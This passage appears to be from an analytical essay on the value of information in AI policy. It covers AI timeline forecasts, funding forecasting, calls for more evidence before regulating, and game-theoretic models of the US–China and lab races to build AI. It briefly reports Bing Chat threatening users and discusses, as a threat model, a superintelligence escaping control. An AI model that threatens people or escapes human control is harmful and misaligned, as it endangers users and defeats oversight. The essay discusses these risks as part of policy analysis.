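Some campaigners for an indefinite pause argue that people talk too much about AI timelines. They say we have known for years that the danger is too great and too near, and that a pause is the right demand whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten. If those premises are right, so is their reasoning, because knowing the date has no value for a choice when the same option is best at every plausible date.

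The campaigners then advise other people to avoid any project that a new forecast might lead them to abandon, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a robust project scores 5 regardless of when AI arrives, a second scores 10 if it arrives soon and 2 if it arrives late, and a third scores the reverse. If the two dates are equally likely, the second and third projects each average 6, so both beat the robust one even without knowing the date. Someone who knew the date could always choose the project that scores 10, so the information is worth 4 points.

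The campaigners have a better complaint about how people use forecasts. They see people drop projects that might do the most good in 2029 for quicker, worse ones, as if work that continues past the median date had no value. Forecasts can do harm when people misuse them this way.

A researcher at an AI company once made another case against timeline work, in an essay they no longer stand by. The researcher and several colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, but this hadn't helped them prepare much. They still had to study each system once it existed and alert people who had ignored the forecasts. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns whether foresight changed what people did, but it comes from people who would have done much the same work whatever the timeline.

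One reply to the campaigners lists choices that do depend on the date. Campaigners need a different political strategy if the present US administration will make the crucial decisions than if a later one will. If those decisions are many years off, the people making them may have forgotten what anyone said in 2025, which favours research over publicity. The date also affects when donors should spend their money, whether today's technical research will apply to the systems that matter, and whether a young person should go to graduate school.

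Suppose a student could start safety work now or first spend five years on a doctorate that would triple what she achieves each year. If her work counts only until AI transforms the world in *N* years, starting now gives *N* years' worth of ordinary work and the doctorate gives 3(*N* − 5), so the doctorate is better only if *N* is more than 7.5. Learning that the date is six years away rather than nine would change her career, but learning that it is 15 years away rather than 12 is worth nothing to her because she would choose the doctorate either way. So the claim that we already know enough still holds for people who would demand a pause at any date, but it is weaker as advice to everyone else.

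### Cook's estimate for funders

Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tried to measure what more accurate timelines are worth to people who fund AI safety. The calculation extends a model from Cook and Corlouer (2022), *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, in which a single funder decides how much capital to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%.

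Cook compared a short forecast for artificial general intelligence, with a median arrival date of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. Each forecast has its own best spending plan. The table gives the probability that things go well, discounted for time, under each plan.

| Spending plan | If the short forecast is right | If the medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
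| Best for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who was wrongly certain of the medium forecast would therefore gain 20% by correcting the error, and one who was wrongly certain of the short forecast would gain 35%. Cook's summary gives 40% for the first correction and 20% for the second. These figures seem to be the wrong way round, because Cook also says in the discussion that people convinced of short timelines have the most to gain. Changing the funder's confidence by less than about 10 percentage points makes little or no difference.

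These gains assume that the funder is wrong, so they overstate the value of information. On the figures in the table, perfect information would raise the chance of success for a funder who is 95% sure of the short forecast from 0.209 to 0.211, a gain of about 1%. For a funder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely, the gain is at most 10%, and probably less because a compromise plan may do better than either plan in the table. Quoting 40% as the benefit of a grant for timeline research would be a mistake, and such research can't deliver certainty anyway. Someone who thinks a particular funder is badly overconfident can reasonably expect a larger gain from correcting them.

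The parameters in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* are Cook's best guesses. One commenter thought that a 2% discount rate was much too high if it represents existential risks other than AI, and was surprised that the model begins its greatest effort after AGI's most likely arrival date. The forecasts also need replacing, since the short-timelines one put a quarter of its probability on 2025 or earlier.

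Cook concluded that funders had reason to spend faster whichever timeline forecast they believed, because they were spending more slowly than even the medium forecast justified. A better forecast could only help them decide how much faster to spend.

### Questions that change beliefs but not decisions

McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions from their interviews by how much the answers would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A first round, at about a minute per question, narrowed down the 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made careful forecasts on 13 of them and, for comparison, on ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Eleven AI experts answered smaller selections of the questions.

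For each question, forecasters gave the probability of the event, *c*, and their estimate of extinction, *U*, if it happened. The score is

$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where *D* measures how far the new probability is from the old one. A shocking event therefore scores low if the forecaster thinks it almost impossible. Dividing by the highest score possible for that forecaster gives the share of their uncertainty that the answer would remove, which is the measure in the earlier table of studies.

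The superforecasters' top question was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about some topics. The question of whether the world will still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070 scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters.

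McCaslin and colleagues call their score the "value of information". That name is accurate for someone who only chooses which probability to announce and is rewarded according to a particular scoring rule for forecasts. But they also suggest that an event matters to policy in proportion to how strongly it bears on extinction and how likely people are to observe it. This is the first of the two mistakes, because a question can score well even if its answer wouldn't change any policy.

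The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. If AI did cause large-scale deaths and the response failed, their estimates would rise about 23-fold, which would take that average to roughly 6%. In the running example, delay is better than full speed only when the risk at full speed is above 7.5%, so even this answer wouldn't change the choice. The comparison is rough, because the example covers all catastrophes and the study covers only extinction. The answer might also not arrive until 2050, far too late for a decision about pausing now. By contrast, a question whose answer would move somebody's estimate from 8% to 6% could change their choice, although it would remove very little uncertainty.

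The study's finding that interviews produce questions that change beliefs more than popular questions do still stands, though it comes from a handful of forecasters. The claim that such questions are useful to policymakers is weakened. Supporting it also requires naming a decision, finding its break-even point, and checking whether the answer could arrive in time and move beliefs past that point.

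### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 a forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, and finds hardly any cases where a forecast demonstrably improved decisions. The forecaster thinks people enjoy forecasting enough that it feels useful even when it isn't, such as when someone corrects a market on an AI question from 57% to 53%.

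Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of forecasting, made its Forecasting Fund inactive on 30 March, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. In its *Request for Proposals*, the foundation had asked for forecasts that guide action. As an example of one that doesn't, it gave a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which has no clear implications for most people's choices. Forecasts of what would happen under a particular policy, such as a carbon tax, are more often useful.

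In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior US national security officials, but that most details were confidential. One public example is its tournament, which helped inspire a funder's call for better tests of AI ability. A critic answered that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute. If so, even accurate forecasts from the institute had no value for the companies' decisions.

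A former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, thinks forecasters answer questions that officials haven't asked. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* describes ministers who couldn't read a graph properly and officials who needed help finding out which risks to consider. According to the essay, forecasts help most when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. The benefit comes from the argument that follows, which accuracy scores don't measure.

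In the same LessWrong debate, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an organiser of annual AI forecasting surveys says they are meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and to identify good forecasters. They aren't meant to produce predictions that are directly useful for important decisions. The organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and considered it a borderline use of time.

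The lack of visible results is evidence against forecasting, but the $100 million already spent can't be recovered. Donors should weigh the cost of the next grant against how much it might improve decisions. According to a commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. If forecasts at that price guided $1 billion of other spending, they would pay for themselves by making it 1.6% more effective. Work that guides nobody's spending or policy isn't worth funding at any price. The institute's chief executive argued that forecasting should get a small share of AI policy budgets if it is changing people's views, but those changes are worth paying for only if they lead to better choices.

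The correction weakens the case for ending all forecasting grants. That case is still strong against subsidies for general platforms and for slightly more accurate probabilities, but it is much less convincing against a forecast someone has commissioned for a decision they are about to make.

### Calls for more research before acting

Opponents of AI rules often say governments should wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he said the state's approach needed to be based on evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks", meaning the risks that AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

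In the running example, suppose that each year spent waiting for a study's result takes one point off the value of a good transition and does nothing for safety. It is then worth waiting up to about 11 months for perfect information, about four months for the study that is right 90% of the time, and no time at all for the one that is right 80% of the time. People could also start the delay and learn during it, as in the flexible plan.

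The person asking for research should also say in advance which result would change the policy. If no result would persuade them to support a law, they already oppose it, and if they would support it whatever the result, there is no reason to wait for the research.

Demanding strong evidence before acting can imply an extreme view about the harm of acting. In the earlier example of a permanent law that gains 10 if a harm is real and loses 4 if it isn't, passing the law is better than never passing it once the harm is more than 29% likely. A legislator who insists on 90% certainty is acting as if a mistaken law would lose 90 rather than 4. Such a standard makes more sense for policies that are very damaging or hard to reverse. Seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise argue roughly this when they ask for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies. They also call for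 a plan that matches policies to different conditions in society, which would help to show which results would change which policies. Casper and colleagues find this proposal too vague to use.

Critics of waiting for more evidence argue mainly that waiting may not produce it. AI companies control much of the evidence and decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. A lack of harm so far can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. By Laplace's rule, nine successes still leave about a 9% chance of failure next time.

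This argument also applies to the example of the law, where the harm is 40% likely to be real. If researchers would have only a 10% chance of detecting a real harm, finding nothing lowers the probability to 37.5%. That is still above 29%, so the law is worth passing whatever they find, and their research is worth nothing for this choice. If disclosure rules raised the chance of detection to 90%, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 6%, and legislators could safely drop the law. The research would then be worth 2 points, provided that waiting for it didn't reduce the good the law could do.

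Calls for more evidence are therefore weaker when their supporters don't say how the evidence will appear or what they would do with it. Casper and colleagues make a strong case for requiring companies to disclose information, but the same reasoning doesn't show that governments should restrict AI development now. They also observe that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies. These are reasons to check the researchers' evidence carefully, but people with a financial interest can still be right that a study is worth waiting for.

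The productivity of safety research is worth studying because different findings would lead to different policies. Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. In this scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so the danger has to halve about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the regulator needs at least about 17 months and has 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

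Better evidence also helps when the promises can be kept. Gan's plan that begins with a full year of safety research guards against the research being less productive than assumed. Evidence that the assumption is right would allow a plan that begins with only 7.5 months of research, and would cut customers' loss over five years from 13% to 4.1%.

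## Choosing when rivals respond

A rival's behaviour often depends on what it expects us to do, unlike whether safety research works. A government or company that sees us race may speed up, and one that sees us slow down may slow down too, or may use the opportunity to get ahead. If our choice affects the rival's, it is a mistake to assume the rival is equally likely to race whatever we do. That probability needs a separate estimate for each of our options, as does the risk of catastrophe.

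### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who say that nobody can afford to slow down often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as the economist Charles Jones does for the labs. The term has an exact meaning, which depends on how each side ranks four outcomes. From best to worst, the rankings in the two games that matter most here are:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** racing alone, both holding back, both racing, holding back alone.
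- **Stag hunt:** both holding back, racing alone, both racing, holding back alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each side whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Some writers call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

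Suppose two countries could each race to build superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 100 to a country, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth 20, and catastrophe is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 60. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. (These are each country's own values, so they differ from those in the running example.)

| What a country and its rival do | Risk 20% if one races, 30% if both do | Risk 50% if one races, 60% if both do |
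|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 80 | 50 |
| Both race | 42 | 24 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 16 | 10 |

At a 20% risk, the lone racer gets 0.8 × 100 = 80. When both race at a 30% risk, each gets 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 42. The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma because 80 is more than 60. The last column is a stag hunt because 50 is less than 60.

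The game changes when the lone racer's risk reaches 40%, because a 60% chance of 100 is worth 60, the same as joint restraint. If joint restraint were worth 80, the game would change at 20%, and if it were worth 30, at 70%. Two people who value joint restraint differently can therefore agree about how dangerous racing is and still disagree, without either making a mistake, about which game the countries are playing.

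### One probability or two

Suppose an official believes the rival is 70% likely to race, and uses that figure to evaluate both racing and holding back. In the stag hunt, racing scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 24 = 31.8 and holding back scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, so the official recommends racing.

But perhaps the rival can see what we do and would race mainly out of fear. Suppose it would certainly race if we did, but would have an 80% chance of holding back if we held back. Racing is then worth 24, and holding back is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. The official's 70% would be an accurate forecast if our own country were 62.5% likely to race, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to race, because the rival's choice depends on ours.

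Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example with the right kind of probability. In it, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If America holds back without an agreement, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. If those are the only two options, America should build it. But if an agreement with inspections could lower the chance that China builds it below 10%, America should sign it and hold back.

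A country can correctly use a single probability that its rival will hold back when the two sides choose in secret, because neither can respond to the other. In the stag hunt, it should then hold back if that probability is more than 58%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should race regardless of how likely its rival is to hold back.

When rivals can see each other's choices, restraint can make sense even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival will always answer racing with racing, we can't get the 80 for racing alone, and racing is worth only 42. Holding back is then better if there is more than a 59% chance that the rival will do the same. But it is just as mistaken to assume that a rival will copy our restraint because we want it to. A rival that can race without our noticing in time does better by racing.

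### How high the risk has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes an argument by Hunter Ash that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI. Ash says a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if safety advocates are right, making an advanced AI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that holds back from building one therefore has nothing to retaliate with. He thinks deterrence fails unless "your P(doom) is well north of 50%".

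The post replies with a formula. Suppose winning is better than a world where nobody builds superintelligence by an amount *W*, and catastrophe is worse than that world by an amount *D*. A country prefers joint restraint to racing alone if the risk *q* satisfies

$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

In our table, winning is 40 points better than restraint and catastrophe is 60 points worse, so the threshold is 40%. It would be 50% only if catastrophe were as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

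Ash mistakenly gives one threshold for everybody. A 67% risk is the right threshold for someone who thinks winning is twice as good as catastrophe is bad, but most people who fear extinction don't have those values. Correcting the mistake weakens his conclusion, which now needs a premise about how the two outcomes compare.

The same goes for the post's title. The author considers a ratio of nine to one conservative, and infers from the lab leaders' risk estimates that cooperation with China should be possible. But we can't infer the lab leaders' values from those estimates. In the running example, never building advanced AI is worth 10, which is 90 less than a good transition and only 10 more than catastrophe. Someone with those values would prefer a permanent joint ban to racing alone only if the risk were above 90%. The same person values a two-year delay at 83.3, and would prefer a joint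 delay to racing alone if the risk were above about 17%. So the kind of restraint on offer can matter more than the risk estimate.

A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised a related doubt. A leader who would otherwise die of old age could live more or less forever with superintelligence, so the appeal of winning might outweigh the fear of catastrophe. The author replied that people in government don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. They disagree about values and psychology, and neither has made a game theory error.

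Ash also fears that a rival will build superintelligence in secret and win. According to the post, the harm of losing doesn't affect which of the two games we are in, because it isn't part of the comparison between joint restraint and racing alone. But it affects how much trust an agreement needs. If losing were worth 0 instead of 20, a country in our stag hunt would have to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back, rather than 58%.

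Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an arms control agreement would be unstable because of the incentive to break it and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". These are separate problems. An incentive to cheat on a partner who is keeping the agreement exists only in the prisoner's dilemma, and removing it means changing the payoffs or punishing cheating. In a stag hunt, fear alone can make an agreement fail, and better inspections can reduce that fear.

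### RAND's models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a careful pace or to accelerate. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared dangers. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

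Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth the danger, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

Otherwise it is a coordination game. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%, so that the left side is 24. A shared loss of 10 then makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, while a loss of 30 makes it a coordination game. Despite its title, the report doesn't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma, and its conclusion that the answer depends on the payoffs still holds.

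The report assumes that the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no danger by joining in. This assumption, which the report lists among its limitations, makes joining a race look better than it may be. In our table, a second racer adds ten percentage points of risk, and joining is still better than holding back. If the risk from one racer is 50%, holding back while a rival races is better only if the risk from two racers exceeds 83%.

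Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared loss is 10 and neither pace of development earns anything before AGI. Suppose also that each country develops carefully until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. Keeping the agreement to develop carefully is worth 60. A country that breaks it gets 74 if AGI arrives in that same round, but only 50 if it doesn't, because the rival then accelerates too. Both keep the agreement if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%.

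A game that would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once can allow stable cooperation when each side has time to respond to the other. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice that the other side has sped up, so faster detection makes an agreement easier to keep. As AGI gets closer, the same delay becomes more dangerous.

Repeating a game doesn't always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma that leads the United States and China to sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes their rivalry worse, as do the prospects of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

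### Companies that watch each other

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two AI companies would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, the companies can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research.

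Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race at top speed, and safety research advances at 60% of that speed. If the companies slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 6% a year. They give up four percentage points of growth, so both do better by slowing down if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 4% a year.

Two AI companies may both prefer joint restraint to joint racing and still race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh work out how each company would respond to the other. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risks, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable, and a company that gets too far ahead stops until safety research or its rival catches up.

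These companies care only about their own future profits, which a disaster would end. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the rest of humanity. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can use new systems internally for months before anyone else learns of them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They start from the supporters' usual assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, they argue, a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to stop the project, an AI able to defeat any army might escape control, and even an obedient one could let its controllers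 overthrow democracy at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

They conclude too quickly that a "non-negligible probability" of these disasters is enough to make both countries prefer not to build superintelligence. A 20% risk is not negligible, yet in our table it leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers show that both countries would be better off if neither raced, but that is true in a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. The game is a stag hunt only if each country also prefers joint restraint to winning alone.

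Their other premises can fill this gap. If racing alone brings a 25% chance of a ruinous war as well as a 20% risk of losing control, the lone racer succeeds only 60% of the time and does no better than it would under joint restraint. A state that mainly wants to be safe also has less to gain from supremacy. If it values winning at 70 instead of 100, racing alone with only the 20% risk of losing control is worth 56, less than the 60 it would get from joint restraint. Their conclusion still holds for the cautious states they describe, but it is weaker for a state that values supremacy for its own sake.

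The paper's payoff table doesn't match its text. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, a country gets 2 for holding back against a racer and 1 for racing too, so holding back is always best and there is no dilemma. Swapping the two payoffs in each cell where only one country races produces a stag hunt like the one in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. This looks like a layout error, and the paper's argument doesn't depend on it.

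Katzke and Futerman also say that inspections needn't be perfect, because the trust required falls as the danger of racing rises. Our table supports this. If the risks were 70% for one racer and 80% for two, a country would need to be only 17% sure that its rival was holding back, compared with 58% at the lower risks. But they go too far in suggesting that two states could trust each other simply by demonstrating that they were rational, because in a stag hunt a rational state races if it expects its rival to race.

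Some inspection is therefore necessary, but inspectors who check that a country isn't building superintelligence may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this risk to be manageable as long as such a project needs enormous, easily visible data centres. It would be harder to manage if developers learned to spread the training over many smaller sites.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

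In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which a purely self-interested state would pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state races and wins, and no risk if it pauses to work on safety and still wins. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and catastrophe is worth −*C*.

For two evenly matched states that are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give three cases:

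| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Race, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Pause if the other pauses, and race if it races |
| More than about 8.9 times | Pause, whatever the other does |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning, and it would win safely, so pausing alone makes the world less dangerous. The RAND model assumes that one accelerating country causes the full shared loss whoever wins, so pausing alone doesn't reduce the danger.

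Their threshold also looks much lower than ours, since a 15% risk can be enough for joint restraint, compared with 40% in our table. The difference comes from the payoffs. On a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 100, the threshold of 1.6 makes a joint pause worth about 81 and losing about 61. Because losing is worth that much, there is less to gain from racing.

When one state is ahead, the two states' best choices can differ. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader should then pause even if its rival races, but the laggard should race, because racing is its best hope of overtaking. An agreement that would suit two equal states might therefore fail between unequal ones, because the weaker state would do better by racing.

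Roussel and colleagues were answering a claim by the American Enterprise Institute that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a fair objection to America stopping alone because, in both columns of our table, holding back against a racing rival is worse than racing. But it is a mistake to use it against a moratorium that both countries observe, since China gains no such advantage if it also stops. This weakens the institute's case, which then has to rest on doubts that China would comply or on the other drawbacks it mentions, such as delayed innovation.

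Roussel and colleagues' central conclusion, that a pause can be in a state's own interest, still stands. They add that the necessary conditions may be closer than people think, citing open letters, summit declarations and polls that show growing concern about AI. This evidence is weaker, because we can learn little from a survey of Americans about how much China's leaders value supremacy, and concern may be growing because people think catastrophe is more likely rather than worse. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth the danger.

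One reader of that version doubted that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, and said it mainly wants cheap AI models used widely across its industry. If so, the United States has less reason to fear being the only one to hold back, and a game-theoretic model that assumes both countries want to race makes an agreement look harder to reach than it is.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

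Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making catastrophe worse does nothing to deter countries already in a race. Let *π* be the probability that a newly deployed AGI is safe, *V* the value of the prize, *S* the loser's share of it, *D* the harm a catastrophe does to each country, and *I* the investment needed to deploy. The two options are worth

$$\text{Deploy first: } (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

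$$\text{Wait: } S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when we compare them. For example, suppose the risk is 30% whoever deploys, winning safely is worth 100, losing safely is worth 20, and the investment is negligible. If catastrophe is worth 0, deploying first gives 70 and waiting gives 14. If catastrophe is worth −1,000, deploying first gives −230 and waiting gives −286. Deploying first is better by 56 in both cases.

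Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries deploy despite an expected loss. If the model is right, a country in that region isn't making a mistake. It would prefer that nobody deploy, but it can't bring that about by itself.

The result holds only if the danger is the same whether a country deploys or waits, which means that if it waits, its rival must deploy just as soon and just as dangerously. Suppose instead that when one country waits, there is some chance that its rival waits too, an outcome worth 60 to each. If catastrophe is valued at −1,000, waiting is better when that chance is above about 16%. At −10,000, a 2% chance is enough. So if waiting might prevent a dangerous deployment, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal, and a worse catastrophe favours waiting.

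Tan states that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This assumption may well be true in the last weeks of a close race. But he also uses the result to argue that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that a limited disaster would not slow the race. That is a mistake, because we can't assess either by assuming that the rival's behaviour won't change. An agreement to pause is meant to change it, and a frightening accident might too. Both claims are weaker without the assumption. Tan allows that reliable monitoring could let a leader slow down while its rival is far behind.

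The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* says that because countries share the risk but not the prize, "the rational move is to ignore the risk". This is good advice only for a country that can't affect the risk.

One of Tan's remedies, sharing the prize so that losing is less frightening, works well in our table. Suppose a treaty guarantees the loser 50 instead of 20 and leaves the winner 70 instead of 100. In the middle column, where the risk is 20%, the expected payoff from racing alone then falls from 80 to 56, which is below the 60 for joint restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though racing is no safer. For this to work, the countries would have to believe that the winner would honor the treaty.

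### "Someone else will build it"

The cancellation also fails if one developer is safer than another. In Tan's model, a developer who believes that its own AI is less likely than its rival's to cause a catastrophe has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the developer's risk is 20%, its rival's is 30%, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 points, the premium is 100 points.

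AI companies give reasons like these for taking part. According to Tan, Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned. Altman has said that releasing AI in steps helps society adapt, and that US-led AGI is a hedge against authoritarian versions.

One argument for joining the race to build advanced AI is that someone else will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a new competitor may also make everyone else hurry. Suppose a rival working alone carries a 25% risk of catastrophe. A safer company, whose own risk is 20%, would lead 40% of the time if it entered, but its entry would speed up the race and add three percentage points to the risk, whoever leads. The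 overall risk would then be 26%, which is higher than if the safer company had stayed out.

| Situation | Risk if the rival leads | Risk if the entrant leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival works alone | 25% | – | 25% |
| The safer company enters and nobody speeds up | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| It enters and everyone speeds up | 28% | 23% | 26% |
| The same, but its research also makes the rival two points safer | 26% | 23% | 24.8% |

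The numbers in the third row reverse the conclusion. Entry raises the risk from 25% to 26%, even though the entrant is safer than its rival and somebody would have built the AI anyway.

Entry lowers the risk if the entrant's chance of leading, multiplied by how much safer it is, exceeds the risk it adds. Here the benefit is 40% of five points, or two points, which is less than the three points of added risk. Entry would lower the risk if the company led more than 60% of the time, if it were more than 7.5 points safer, or if it added less than two points of risk.

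To support its case, a company would need an independent assessment of how its systems compare with its rivals', rather than its own opinion of how cautious it is. It would also need evidence about its effect on the race, such as whether competitors released systems sooner or raised more money in response to its products. It would count in the company's favour if competitors adopted safety methods from it that they would not otherwise have developed.

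The company's belief that it is the safest is poor evidence, because its rivals often believe the same about themselves and they can't all be right. If several groups consider entering, the one that most overrates its own safety is the most likely to go ahead. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In our example, an entrant that was no safer than its rival would raise the total risk to 28%.

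The laboratories can reply that this calculation leaves out their influence on everyone else. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, the leaders of other labs soon backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. They might have ignored a company that had no leading model to slow down. Suppose that having the safer company at the frontier makes an effective slowdown ten percentage points more likely, and that such a slowdown would cut the risk by 15 points. Its influence then reduces the expected risk by 1.5 points, and entry lowers the total from 26% to 24.5%. But an agreement between fewer companies might have been easier to reach. The strongest evidence for the laboratories' case would be an actual slowdown that depended on their taking part.

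They can also argue that it matters who succeeds. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Suppose a safe outcome is worth 100 if the entrant leads and 80 if its rival does. Without entry the expected value is 0.75 × 80 = 60, and with entry it is

$$0.6 \times 0.72 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 0.77 \times 100 = 65.4$$

Entry is now the better choice, although it makes catastrophe more likely. It would still be the better choice if the entrant valued its own success only 4% more than its rival's. This reasoning is consistent, but it differs from the safety argument, and people who don't share the entrant's preference have no reason to accept the extra risk. The rival can reason the same way about its own success.

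Leaving the race is a separate decision from entering it. If a company closes after speeding up the race, its competitors may not slow down again, and they may hire its staff and take over its computers. In our example, closing lowers the risk only if it removes more than two of the three points of risk that the company's entry added. Someone can therefore believe that founding the company was a mistake and still have good reason to keep it open.

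## Planning when arrival dates are uncertain

People often plan a career, a grant or a law around one date for the arrival of advanced AI. Usually they choose their median, the date by which they think arrival is 50% likely. But the best plan if AI arrives on that date can be the wrong plan given the other dates on which it might arrive.

The newsletter Multiplier gives the example of someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028 or start work on AI policy at once. The degree uses up two years of work, makes each later year 40% more useful, and stops mattering after 2036. To keep the sums short, suppose there are only two possibilities. If AI ends the benefit after 2031, the degree adds 40% to three years of work, or 1.2 years, so the student ends up 0.8 years behind. Otherwise it adds 40% to eight years of work, or 3.2 years, and the student ends up 1.2 years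 ahead. If the early case is 55% likely, the average result is

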